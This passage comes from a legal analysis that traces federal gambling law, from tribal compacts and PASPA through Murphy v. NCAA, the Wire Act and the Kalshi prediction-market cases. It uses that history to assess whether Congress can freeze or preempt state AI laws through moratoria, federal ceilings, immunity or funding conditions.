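Congress expected some states to refuse to bargain, so it required states to negotiate in good faith and let tribes sue those that did not. A judge could order the two sides to reach an agreement within 60 days. If they failed, a mediator would choose between their final offers.

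The Seminole Tribe used this procedure against Florida in 1991, after the state refused to negotiate over some casino games. The Supreme Court ruled for Florida by five votes to four in *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996), holding that Congress could not use its commerce powers to remove a state's immunity from suit in federal court. Afterwards a state could refuse to negotiate, unless it had consented to be sued, as California did. The Interior Department responded with rules that let its secretary authorise games when a state claimed immunity, but a federal appeals court rejected them in 2007 in a case from Texas.

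The compact system survived without its enforcement mechanism. About 240 tribes in 29 states now run gambling businesses. States kept signing compacts because the agreements let them limit the casinos and often gave them a share of the revenue, while tribes gained legal certainty and sometimes exclusive rights to certain games. Twenty-two years before the sports-betting ruling, *Seminole Tribe* also showed that part of a federal gambling law could fail because of how Congress treated the states, even where Congress plainly had power over the subject.

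### The freeze on sports betting

Tribal casinos and new state lotteries made legal gambling ordinary in much of the country, but sports betting remained illegal nearly everywhere outside Nevada. In the late 1980s several states considered sports pools, in which players predict the results of several games at once. Cohen writes that the professional leagues saw the pools as a first step towards full legalisation and went to Congress to stop them nationwide. Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey, a former basketball star, sponsored their bill as a way to protect the integrity of sport. The Justice Department opposed it, but it became law in 1992 as the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA).

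According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), PASPA made it unlawful for a state to run, license or authorise sports betting, and for private operators to offer it under a state's authority. It did not make sports betting a federal crime, but the attorney general or a sports league could ask a judge to stop a violation. An illegal bookmaker in Chicago therefore did not violate PASPA, although a casino taking the same bets under an Illinois licence would have. Congress did not expect the law to cost federal police and prosecutors much, because the states would do most of the enforcement under their existing bans.

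Four states qualified for exemptions, which covered betting that a state had itself run at some point between 1976 and August 1990, or that was both legal and in operation shortly before Congress acted. Nevada kept its casino sportsbooks, while Oregon, Delaware and Montana kept narrower lotteries or pools. Bets on horse races, dog races and the ball game jai alai were exempt everywhere. In its report, the Senate committee called all such gambling harmful but said it did not wish to threaten Nevada's economy or to act retroactively against Oregon and Delaware (quoted in Doyle 2002, *Sports Gambling in School*).

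The exemptions covered only the kinds of betting a state had already offered. In 2009, Delaware tried to offer bets on single games, but a federal appeals court limited it to the multi-game football bets it had sold in 1976. A freeze like this favours states that act first, so the FRONTIER Act's bar on "new" state obligations could favour California, New York and Illinois.

Congress gave New Jersey one year to join the exempted states by legalising sports betting in Atlantic City, but the legislature did not act in time. By 2011 the city's casinos faced heavy competition, partly from casinos on tribal land and in nearby states, and New Jersey's voters approved sports betting. The legislature authorised it in 2012, and the leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing its own bans for casinos and racetracks, and the leagues won again in the lower courts. In 2018 the Supreme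 Court struck down the whole act because it gave orders to state legislatures.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and in 2001 Senator John McCain of Arizona proposed ending Nevada's exemption for college and amateur sports. His proposal followed a recommendation that a federal gambling commission had adopted by five votes to three. Nevada's defenders called the plan an unfair burden on the state's economy and an intrusion on state authority. Doyle, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, thought their constitutional objections faced "something of an uphill climb." The bill failed, and the Supreme Court did not consider PASPA's basic defect for another 16 years.

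Americans kept betting on sports under PASPA, but nobody knows how much. The federal commission reported in 1999 that estimates of illegal sports betting ranged from $80 billion to $380 billion a year. Shortly before the 2018 ruling, the casino industry's trade association, which wanted PASPA repealed, put the figure at about $150 billion. Nevada's legal sportsbooks took roughly $5 billion in bets in 2017.

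Estimates of total illegal betting are unreliable because illegal bookmakers publish no accounts and the people who circulated the largest numbers often wanted the law changed. The totals also count every dollar staked, including winnings that bettors staked again, so customers' losses were a small fraction of them. They don't measure how much illegal betting PASPA caused, since bookmakers were busy long before it passed in 1992 and offshore websites began taking American bets a few years afterward. There is firmer evidence that PASPA kept most legal sports betting in Nevada for 26 years without coming close to ending illegal betting.

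### Help for states that allow betting

The federal government took a different approach to horse racing. Once states began to legalise off-track betting, a shop in one state could take bets on a race in another without paying the track that staged it. The Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978 settled the resulting dispute by allowing a betting business to accept an interstate wager only with the consent of the track and the racing commissions of both the state where the race is run and the state where the business takes the bet. The track must also have an agreement with the owners and trainers of the horses.

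Congress took the act's opening principles almost word for word from the federal commission that studied gambling in 1976. The commission recommended that states decide which forms of gambling to allow, and that the federal government protect national interests and stop one state from interfering with another's policy. In 2000 Congress extended the act to bets by telephone and computer where both states involved allow them. The act has lasted because a state that dislikes the arrangement can stay out of it.

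Internet gambling then revived the problem that the Louisiana Lottery had posed. Websites in the Caribbean and Europe took bets from people in states where those bets were illegal, and state police could not reach the owners. The federal government could not reach many of them either, so Congress targeted the payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses from accepting card payments, bank transfers or cheques for unlawful internet bets. It also directed federal regulators to make banks and card networks adopt procedures to identify and block such payments.

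Under the 2006 act, whether a bet is unlawful depends mostly on other federal laws and on the law of the place where the customer makes it or the business receives it. The act itself does not list forbidden games. It exempts a bet that begins and ends in one state if that state's law authorises the bet and requires checks on the customer's age and location. The exemption applies even if the data passes through other states, as internet traffic often does.

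Some offshore companies left the American market at once, while others stayed until 2011, when federal prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest remaining poker sites. The exemption for bets within one state has arguably mattered more in the long run, because it gave states a legal model for their own online gambling. But the Wire Act still seemed to prohibit such gambling.

### The Justice Department changes its mind about the Wire Act

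The difficulty came from one phrase in the 1961 Wire Act. The act bans sending bets, or information that helps people place them, "on any sporting event or contest." It then bans sending messages that entitle someone to money as a result of bets, or for information that helped with them, without mentioning sport. The act covers only sports betting if the phrase applies to every ban in the sentence, but it also covers online lotteries, poker and casino games if the phrase applies only to the words just before it.

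The question of whether the Wire Act covers more than sports betting hardly arose until gambling moved online. According to the First Circuit's ruling in *NH Lottery Commission v. Rosen* (2021), a federal appeals court read the act as limited to sports in 2002. The Justice Department took the opposite view in a 2005 letter to Illinois, which was considering a website to sell lottery tickets. The department warned that sales to people in Illinois would break federal law if the data travelled through another state.

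New York and Illinois asked again in December 2009, pointing to the 2006 exemption. The Justice Department's Criminal Division stood by its reading but admitted that the two statutes were hard to reconcile, since a state lottery could comply with the 2006 act and still violate the 1961 Wire Act. It asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives binding legal advice within the executive branch, to resolve this. In 2011 that office concluded that the Wire Act covers only sports betting. Several states then began selling lottery tickets online, and in 2013 Nevada, New Jersey and Delaware opened legal online poker or casino sites.

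In November 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel reversed its position on the Wire Act, finding the statute unambiguous and reading all but one of its bans as applying to every kind of bet. The office acknowledged that states had relied on its earlier opinion but did not think this was reason enough to keep it. The new reading put even in-store sales of New Hampshire's lottery at risk, because the lottery's systems used backup servers in other states. The lottery had sent $87.2 million to the state's schools in the 2018 fiscal year. The Justice Department promised not to prosecute for 90 days and later extended that period several times. In April 2019 it announced that it was still deciding whether the Wire Act applied to state lotteries.

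New Hampshire had already sued. In January 2021 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that the act's bans apply only to sports betting. *Sports and Only Sports*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the judges did not find the sentence clear on its own. The 2018 reading also led to strange results, since sending a lottery bet across a state line would have been a crime but sending advice on how to place one would have been lawful. The Biden administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling binds only the courts in that region, although no appeals court has ruled the other way.

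Congress did not amend the disputed sentence during these years. States relied on one executive opinion to create online lotteries and nearly lost them because of another, so states and AI companies have reason to be cautious about a federal policy that depends on how officials interpret an old statute.

### How far Washington has deferred to the states

Blakey and Kurland wrote in 1978 that federal policy had usually "merely supported" the states' choices. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1999, in a passage that Doyle quotes. The Court noted that Congress had approved tribal compacts and generally exempted state-run lotteries and casinos from federal restrictions, and concluded that Congress had decided to defer to differing state policies and even to promote them. The 2006 payments law also fits this description.

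Federal deference to the states has never been complete. Federal officials had their own reasons to fight organised crime, and the Wire Act still forbids sending a sports bet from one state to another, even if both allow betting. Congress also has to choose between states when their policies conflict. In 1890 it sided with the states that banned lotteries against Louisiana, which allowed one.

Cohen sees PASPA as a repeat of the lottery laws, with Congress again overriding some states to restrict gambling, and supporters of both did want less gambling. But the Louisiana company sold nine-tenths of its tickets to people in other states, while New Jersey wanted to license bets in its own casinos and racetracks. Congress also used different means. It stopped lottery companies from using the mail, a service it controlled, whereas PASPA restricted the laws that state legislatures could pass.

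Both sides of the AI debate can use this distinction. A California rule on training may affect customers everywhere, much as Louisiana's lottery did. An Illinois rule on therapy chatbots mainly affects people in Illinois, and the history of gambling regulation offers little support for overriding it. That history also has no good example of a federal ceiling like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because Congress has never written a national gambling code and barred states from going further.

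Congress has mostly backed the states' choices on gambling. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA) was its one broad attempt to freeze those choices, and the sports leagues defended the law in court for its last six years before losing. The federal government's position on prediction markets is now a serious departure from this pattern. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, maintains that state gambling laws do not apply to these markets.

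## Does the 2018 sports-betting ruling stop Congress from freezing state AI laws?

The ruling only partly stops Congress. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Congress can still override state AI laws by regulating AI companies itself. Lawyers disagree about whether it can freeze state laws without setting any rules for companies, as in the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025.

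### New Jersey's two laws

PASPA, the 1992 act that froze sports betting, made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" betting on sport, which New Jersey's 2012 law plainly did. When the leagues sued, the state answered that Congress had no power to control what its legislature did. A divided federal appeals panel rejected that argument because PASPA did not require the states to "lift a finger." The majority also thought a state could repeal its ban without authorising anything. New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government opposed the request, writing that the state was free to repeal its prohibitions "in whole or in part." The Court turned the case down in 2014.

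New Jersey's legislators took up the suggestion. Their 2014 law repealed the state's betting bans for customers aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos, without expressly authorising betting there. It kept the bans for New Jersey college teams and for college events held in the state. The appeals court ruled against New Jersey again, reasoning that a repeal limited to chosen places and operators amounted to authorising betting. The judges declined to say how much of a ban a state could repeal without authorising betting.

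The Supreme Court first had to decide what "authorize" meant. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a state authorises an activity when it repeals all or part of a ban on it. A state does not authorise its residents to eat apples, because apples were never illegal. Sports betting was illegal in most states in 1992, so a repeal gave casinos a right they had lacked. On that reading, PASPA required states to keep their old bans, and the Justice Department had already conceded that such a requirement would be unconstitutional. Alito added that the leagues' narrower reading would not have saved the law, because Congress would still have been dictating what a state legislature could do.

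### Why the ban counted as an order

The anticommandeering rule rests mainly on two earlier cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a federal requirement that states either take ownership of low-level radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court reasoned in both cases that Congress can regulate people but cannot use state governments as its agents.

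The leagues pointed out that both of those laws had required states to do something, while PASPA only prohibited them from doing something. Alito called the distinction "empty." He imagined Congress ordering the states with legal betting to outlaw it and the other states to keep their bans, and saw no reason why the first order would intrude more on a state than the second.

He also gave three reasons for the rule. Dividing power between two governments protects individual liberty. Voters can tell whom to blame for a policy when the government that chose it also carries it out. And Congress weighs costs more carefully when it has to pay them. PASPA did poorly on the last two counts. New Jersey would have had to keep enforcing a policy its own voters had rejected, and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the act would cost the federal government nothing.

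### The test for a valid override

The leagues and the Justice Department also defended PASPA as ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a federal law can preempt state law only if it uses a power that the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors. In express, field and conflict preemption alike, the Court explained, Congress restricts private actors or gives them rights, a state law conflicts with those restrictions or rights, and the federal law prevails.

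The wording of the statute does not decide the matter. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed earlier federal controls on airlines and provided that no state could "enact or enforce" a law relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services." Alito read that provision, which looks like an order to the states, as giving airlines a federal right to conduct their business subject only to federal constraints. He read the 2012 Arizona immigration decision similarly, reasoning that the federal registration rules placed duties on immigrants and also gave them a right to be free from any other registration requirement.

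PASPA's main clause neither gave anyone a right to offer bets nor restricted bookmakers, since a company that opened a sportsbook would not have violated it. One way to apply the test is to ask how a private person could use the statute in court. An airline fined by a state over its fares can plead the 1978 act as a defence, but a New Jersey casino could not have used PASPA that way.

### Why the rest of the act fell

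PASPA's second clause did regulate private actors, barring operators from offering sports betting under a state's authority. New Jersey did not challenge that clause, but six justices struck down the whole act because they thought Congress would not have wanted the remaining parts without the main clause. On its own, the second clause would have had the strange effect of prohibiting sports betting only in states that had legalised it.

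Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented and accused the majority of taking a "wrecking ball" to the act. She thought Congress would clearly have preferred a direct ban on licensed betting businesses to no law at all, and that voters would have known to blame Congress for the ban. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with her about the second clause, which he thought Congress might have meant as a backup. But he joined the majority on commandeering, so seven justices endorsed that part of the ruling. Ginsburg assumed for the sake of argument that the order to the states was invalid, and no justice wrote in defence of it.

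The disagreement matters for bills that combine federal duties with an override, as the FRONTIER Act does. If a court found the override unconstitutional, it would have to ask whether Congress would have passed the duties alone. It may not have, since Republicans accepted the duties in return for the override. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by adding a clause saying that the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part. In a 2020 case about automated calls, several justices wrote that courts should normally follow such a clause.

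### Four statutes under the test

If California tries to fine an AI developer for failing to publish a safety framework, how Congress worded its override of state AI laws determines whether the developer has a federal defence and whether that defence is constitutional.

An AI law built like PASPA would not help the developer. PASPA stopped states from loosening their rules. The AI equivalent would forbid states to legalise therapy by chatbot, but Congress would not ban such therapy itself. Illinois would have to keep its present ban. This is the clearest case of commandeering, and no one in Congress is proposing it. The AI proposals would stop states from tightening their rules, a difference from PASPA that opponents of the moratorium tend to overlook.

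The House moratorium, as quoted in Goodman's *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), would have suspended state laws on AI models and systems "entered into interstate commerce." It imposed no duty on any company and did not mention a right. But in practice, the developer could have cited it as a defense against California's fine, much as an airline can cite the 1978 act. The moratorium therefore resembles the airline act in its effect and PASPA in its lack of federal rules.

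A federal ceiling on state AI laws is much safer constitutionally if it comes with federal duties. Both the June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act would place duties on large developers, so both clearly regulate private actors. Neither would force state officials to help. The June draft would let state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal rules, whereas requiring them to sue would conflict with *Printz*. It is less certain that an override can reach further than the federal rules behind it. The June draft would have displaced California's law on training-data summaries, which Trahan's staff did not count among the laws they would "federalize." The July bill limits its override to the subjects of its federal duties.

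The last option is to give developers immunity. Jared Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay he wrote as a student at Yale Law School, suggests that Congress could choose a cutoff date and shield everyone from civil penalties and lawsuits under state AI laws enacted later. Congress has granted comparable protection before. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Act has shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, including under state law. A 2005 act protects gun makers and dealers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. A federal appeals court in New York rejected a commandeering challenge to the gun law in 2008, and Pennsylvania's highest court also upheld it in 2025, after *Murphy*. The gun law is an imperfect precedent because gun makers already needed federal licences and had to follow other federal rules. But an immunity statute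 expressly gives private actors a right, and it would probably survive a commandeering challenge.

| Statute | Duties on private firms | Rights for private firms | Likely result under *Murphy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASPA's main clause | None | None | Unconstitutional, as the Court held |
| House AI moratorium, 2025 | None | Not stated, but firms could plead it against state enforcement | Disputed |
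| Ceiling with federal duties | Yes | Freedom from extra state duties | Valid, with some doubt if the override is broader than the duties |
| Immunity from state AI laws | None needed | Stated expressly | Probably valid |

### Does a freeze need federal rules behind it?

Several lawyers think it does. Fu and Phillips-Robins state that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* similarly describes *Murphy* as allowing Congress to override state law only when it directly regulates private actors. David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, applied this view to the House moratorium in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025). He concluded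 that it was "not a close case" because the moratorium's text did not purport to regulate private conduct and no federal framework governed AI in private markets.

Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy but constitutional. On this view, Congress satisfies *Murphy* if it gives people a right not to be subject to certain state laws, and a moratorium does that even if it is worded as a command to the states. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the federal rules behind it were too limited.

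*Murphy* contains language that supports both sides. Alito repeatedly described preemption as a federal law that "imposes restrictions or confers rights" on private actors, and the "or" favours Riggs because it suggests that conferring a right could be enough. The Arizona example also favours Riggs, since a right to be free from other registration requirements is a right not to be subject to certain state laws. But in the Arizona case the federal government had already imposed a full set of registration rules, and airlines too remained subject to federal constraints. Alito also ended by saying that Congress can regulate sports gambling directly, but that "if it elects not to do so, each State is free to act." Read strictly, that sentence means Congress cannot decline to regulate and also stop the states from regulating. Fu and Phillips-Robins go further than the opinion, however, when they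 treat the need for a federal scheme as something the Court has held. PASPA gave no one a right, so the Court did not have to decide whether a right alone would be enough.

Riggs's best argument concerns what happens when Congress repeals its own rules. Suppose a valid federal law sets labelling rules for drugs and bars states from adding their own. If Congress later removes the federal rules but keeps the bar on state ones, it is hard to see how the repeal could turn the bar into an order to the states. Likewise, the handgun law in *Printz* would not have become valid if Congress had also regulated gun sales more closely. The Airline Deregulation Act came about partly in this way, as Congress withdrew federal controls and kept the states out. Rubenstein answers that the 1978 act still operated within a comprehensive federal scheme for aviation. AI companies are also subject to some federal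 law, including the ban on deceptive business practices and the civil rights statutes, although none of it was written for AI.

Two of Riggs's other examples are weaker. The First Amendment protects speech without any regulatory apparatus, but it is part of the Constitution, so it does not show what Congress may do by statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave people of every race the same right to make contracts, but Congress passed it under its power to enforce the abolition of slavery, and the limits on that power may differ from those on the commerce power.

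The more interesting argument draws on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed nothing. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out an Illinois rule requiring a particular kind of mudflap on trucks, and no federal rule replaced it. Riggs argues that if courts can remove state laws without a federal replacement, Congress can surely do so by statute.

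The last step does not quite follow. In *Murphy*, Alito distinguished the limits that the Constitution itself places on the states, including implied ones, from the powers it gives Congress. The Constitution can give states direct orders, as when it forbids them to coin money, but Congress cannot. *Bibb* shows that a gap in the law is not in itself unconstitutional, but not that Congress may create one by commanding the states. *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991) gives Riggs some support, because the Court held that the clause gives traders rights they can sue to protect. A right to be free of certain state laws, with no federal rules behind it, is therefore not new.

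A moratorium on new state laws would also protect people in some states but not others, so it seems odd to say that it gives anyone a federal right. In Riggs's example, California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then freezes new state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban. Montana's students could still use AI, but California's could not. Riggs replies that the airline act does not give airlines a right to any particular conduct either. It protects them from a certain type of law, but they must still keep their contracts and obey state laws against prostitution. This reply seems sound, and Congress has created unequal protection before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access but for years let some states keep the taxes they already had.

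Congress made that act permanent in 2016, and it is the closest existing model for an AI freeze. Goodman, who teaches at Rutgers Law School, thinks that even the tax ban is legally doubtful after *Murphy*, and that a ban covering almost every use of AI is far more vulnerable to challenge. A ban's breadth may well influence judges, but commandeering doctrine does not depend on it. Rubenstein himself describes the rule as categorical, so even a mild order to a state is invalid. If so, a broad override that gives companies a genuine right is no more a command to the states than a narrow one.

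Rubenstein's deeper worry is that preemption and commandeering would no longer be distinct if a right could be a mere by-product of a ban on state action. Congress could then order the states to do nearly anything and call the result a right. I don't think the danger is that great, because under Riggs's reading Congress still could not make states pass, enforce or keep restrictions.

He is correct, though, that the House text only implied the right, and judges who wanted it stated explicitly could reasonably have struck the text down.

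Alito's reasons for the rule mostly favour the freeze. A moratorium costs the states nothing to administer, and a governor who cannot enforce an AI law can truthfully tell voters that Congress prevented it. Accountability is less clear when an AI product harms people. They may blame their state for having no rule, and Congress will not have adopted one that they can judge it by.

The legal case for a freeze is weakest where a state law regulates the state's own agencies rather than private companies. Goodman notes that the House text seemed to cover a Texas bill requiring state agencies to disclose when people are dealing with AI. Because that bill regulated the agencies, it is hard to find a private actor whose rights Congress would be protecting. Congress can regulate the states' own activities if it treats private firms the same way. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld limits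 on the release of driver's licence data that applied to both states and businesses. A ban on Texas's instructions to its own agencies would not meet that condition.

Goodman also doubts that Congress has power over purely local AI, such as software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. This objection is weaker because the House text covered only systems that had entered interstate commerce, and under current precedent Congress can regulate local business that substantially affects the national market. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Murphy* that he doubted Congress could ban sports betting within a single state, but no other justice joined him.

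No court has ruled on an AI moratorium. Based on the arguments so far, a freeze limited to laws on private companies seems somewhat more likely to be upheld than struck down, but the outcome is much less certain than either side has claimed.

### Paying states to stand down

Congress can also offer states money to do what it cannot order them to do. Senator Cruz tried this in June 2025 by tying broadband funds to a pause on state AI laws. *Murphy* does not forbid such an offer, because a state can refuse it, but the Court has set separate limits on funding conditions.

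The main case on funding conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Court upheld the condition 7–2. It required the spending to serve the general welfare and the condition to be clear, relate to the purpose of the federal programme, and not require the state to do anything unconstitutional. The offer also could not be so coercive that pressure became compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

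The Court found such compulsion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the case on President Obama's health law. States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of the average state's budget. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes compulsion as the point at which a state has no choice but to accept the federal terms. The Court let the expansion stand but barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money away from states that refused to expand.

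As Cruz's office read it, the Senate condition easily passes the coercion test. An even split of the $500 million would give each state $10 million, which it could decline. On the Democrats' reading, states would also have risked their shares of the existing $42 billion. Even that would probably not have coerced California, which was due about $1.9 billion over several years and spends more than $300 billion a year. West Virginia would have had a better argument, since it was due about $1.2 billion and has a far smaller budget, but its case would still have been weaker than the states' case over Medicaid.

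The states' better objection would have been lack of notice. They had joined the broadband programme under a 2021 law that did not mention AI regulation, and the Supreme Court has said that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they accept the money. A court could do what the Supreme Court did in 2012, upholding the condition on the new funds and protecting the old ones.

It is harder to say whether the condition was related to the programme. Drinking ages affect road safety, which is one purpose of highway spending, but a ban on therapy by chatbot has little to do with rural internet cables. Cruz's text strengthened the connection by letting states spend the new money on AI infrastructure, and the Court has not strictly enforced the requirement that conditions be related to the programme. Rubenstein, who opposed the moratorium, accepted that Congress could use its spending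 power to encourage states to follow federal AI goals if it did not coerce them.

A funding condition also protects companies much less than an override does. California could turn the money down and keep enforcing SB 53. If it took the money and enforced the law anyway, it would usually just lose the grant, and a developer facing a fine might have no defence. These limits apply to conditions that Congress writes, and whether federal agencies can add AI conditions to grants on the president's instructions is a separate question.

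### What drafting can change

Under settled law, Congress can write national rules for AI developers and stop states from adding to them, but it cannot make California repeal SB 53. A valid override would leave that law on the books but unenforceable, so if the override expired after three years, California could start enforcing the law again without a new vote. Congress also cannot require state officials to enforce a federal AI code, although it can invite them to.

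A few changes of wording would considerably strengthen the legal case for a freeze without federal rules. Congress could replace "no State may enforce" with a statement that developers are immune from specified state laws, and exempt the rules that states make for their own agencies. Adding even modest federal duties on the same subjects would answer most of the objections from Fu, Phillips-Robins and Rubenstein, but it would also turn the freeze into a ceiling. Congress would then have to agree on the duties, which it has found much harder than agreeing that fifty sets of rules are too many.

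Doubts about whether a badly drafted freeze is constitutional should not reassure states much. PASPA was unconstitutional from the start, yet it kept most states out of sports betting for 26 years. New Jersey lost in every lower court between 2012 and 2018 before it won in the Supreme Court. A ten-year AI moratorium could block state laws for much of its term before the Supreme Court ruled on it, unless a lower court suspended it early.

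## Can the executive branch override state law without a new act of Congress?

The executive branch can override state law only where an existing statute gives it that power. A valid federal regulation displaces conflicting state law just as a statute does, but an agency can regulate only the subjects that Congress has assigned to it. The dispute over prediction markets is the best current test of how far that power reaches. The CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, has "exclusive jurisdiction" by statute over certain financial contracts, and it argues that these include contracts on the results of games. Three federal appeals courts have ruled on this argument, and two have rejected it. The agencies that President Trump has directed against state AI laws have much weaker statutory authority.

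### How a sports bet might be a swap

Kalshi runs an online exchange for event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. A contract on a football game might cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if the named team wins. Another customer takes the opposite side for 40 cents, and the price moves as people change their minds. Kalshi mainly matches customers with one another, whereas a sportsbook sets the odds and pays the winners itself. However, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, by the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026), notes that Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades.

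The CFTC licensed Kalshi as an exchange in 2020. A licensed exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying in writing that it complies with federal law. It can start selling the contract the next business day, and the CFTC may review it afterwards. In January 2025 Kalshi used this procedure to list sports contracts. According to the Ninth Circuit in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), customers could soon trade on the first pick in the NFL draft, on point spreads, and on combinations that pay more if every part comes true, which bettors call parlays. Sports accounted for 95 percent of Kalshi's revenue in 2025. The company advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states."

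Its legal defence is that these contracts are swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on licensed exchanges. The definition covers any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." In a court brief quoted by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the CFTC argued that a final score "falls easily" within that language, because nobody knows it until the game ends. Results also have financial consequences for teams, broadcasters and advertisers.

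The states answer that a bet is still a bet when an exchange sells it. They have a strong argument from another part of Dodd-Frank, which forbids ordinary people to enter into swaps outside a licensed exchange. If a wager on the Super Bowl is a swap, then Las Vegas sportsbooks have been selling illegal swaps for years, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. PASPA was also still in force when Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010. It would have been odd for Congress to keep New Jersey's casinos out of sports betting while allowing the same bets nationwide on commodity exchanges.

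Kalshi also has a good historical argument. The 2006 law on internet gambling payments excludes trades on CFTC-regulated exchanges from its definition of a bet, so Congress had already distinguished the two. Dodd-Frank also contains a "special rule" that lets the CFTC ban event contracts involving war, assassination, "gaming" and a few other subjects if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Kalshi takes this as a sign that Congress wanted the CFTC to decide which gaming contracts to allow. But the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11 soon after Dodd-Frank, prohibiting gaming contracts outright, and it never enforced that ban against Kalshi's sports contracts.

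### Three appeals courts, two answers

In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop. Kalshi sued both states, and later Ohio and Tennessee. All the appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that protect one side while a case continues, so the judges assessed Kalshi's chances of winning without making a final ruling.

Kalshi won the first appeal in April 2026, when the Third Circuit voted 2–1 in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* to uphold an order that stopped New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against the company's sports contracts. Judge David Porter read the swap definition literally. He reasoned that the result of a game has economic consequences for sponsors, television networks and local communities, and that "the analysis need not go further." New Jersey said the dispute was about sports gambling, but Porter defined the field that federal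 law occupies as trading on federally licensed exchanges and found that Congress had left no room there for state rules. He also found conflict preemption, because Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state regulation and New Jersey's laws would bring it back.

The weight given to state tradition depended largely on whether the field was defined as gambling or derivatives. States have regulated gambling since the founding, but the federal government has regulated derivatives for more than a century. Porter held that even if the presumption against preemption applied, the statute's text overcame it. In a footnote, he added that states have traditionally regulated gambling within their borders but not across them, citing a 2025 Sixth Circuit ruling on horse racing.

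Judge Jane Roth dissented. She conceded that Kalshi's contracts fit comfortably within the definition's wording, but thought the presumption against preemption should apply with special force to gambling. According to JD Supra's *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*, she called the contracts "virtually indistinguishable" from what online sportsbooks sell and pointed out that the CFTC's own Rule 40.11 banned them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Third Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction in Favor of Kalshi* adds that she considered exchange trading only a "subfield," too narrow to support field preemption.

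The ruling is also weaker than an outright win for Kalshi, because the Third Circuit's test required it to show only a "reasonable chance" of success, not that it would probably win. The court defined a reasonable chance as significantly better than negligible.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit unanimously ruled for Nevada. Judge Ryan Nelson accepted an important part of Kalshi's case, that the statute expressly displaces state regulation of swaps traded on a licensed exchange. But he concluded that the sports contracts were bets and therefore not swaps. He also held that because Rule 40.11 prohibited gaming contracts, Kalshi had listed its contracts unlawfully and could not use the special rule to show that Congress had left them to the CFTC. Judge Kenneth Lee wrote separately that the special rule seems to let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts, but he saw no need to resolve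 the point while Rule 40.11 "currently" barred them. The decision let Nevada resume enforcement, according to *Sports Bets or Swaps*, a summary by the law firm Katten.

Four weeks later, the Sixth Circuit went further in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), after a trial judge in Ohio had ruled against Kalshi and one in Tennessee had ruled for it. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons held for a unanimous panel that Kalshi had not shown its contracts to be swaps. She also held, in the alternative, that federal law would not displace the two states' gambling laws even if the contracts were swaps.

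| | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws at issue | New Jersey | Nevada | Ohio and Tennessee |
| Result | 2–1 for Kalshi | 3–0 for Nevada | 3–0 for the states |
| Are the contracts swaps? | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Would state law give way if they were? | Yes | Yes | No |

The states now have the stronger argument, although the text is a closer call than the count of judges suggests. Even Roth agreed that the definition of a swap covers a football result. But the same definition also covers a casino wager, so Kalshi needs a reason in the statute to treat one as a swap and the other as a bet. State tradition matters even without a formal presumption against preemption. Judges who know that states have always controlled betting will want better evidence than a general definition in a banking law before they conclude that Congress transferred that control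 to the federal government.

### The CFTC's lawsuits and rules

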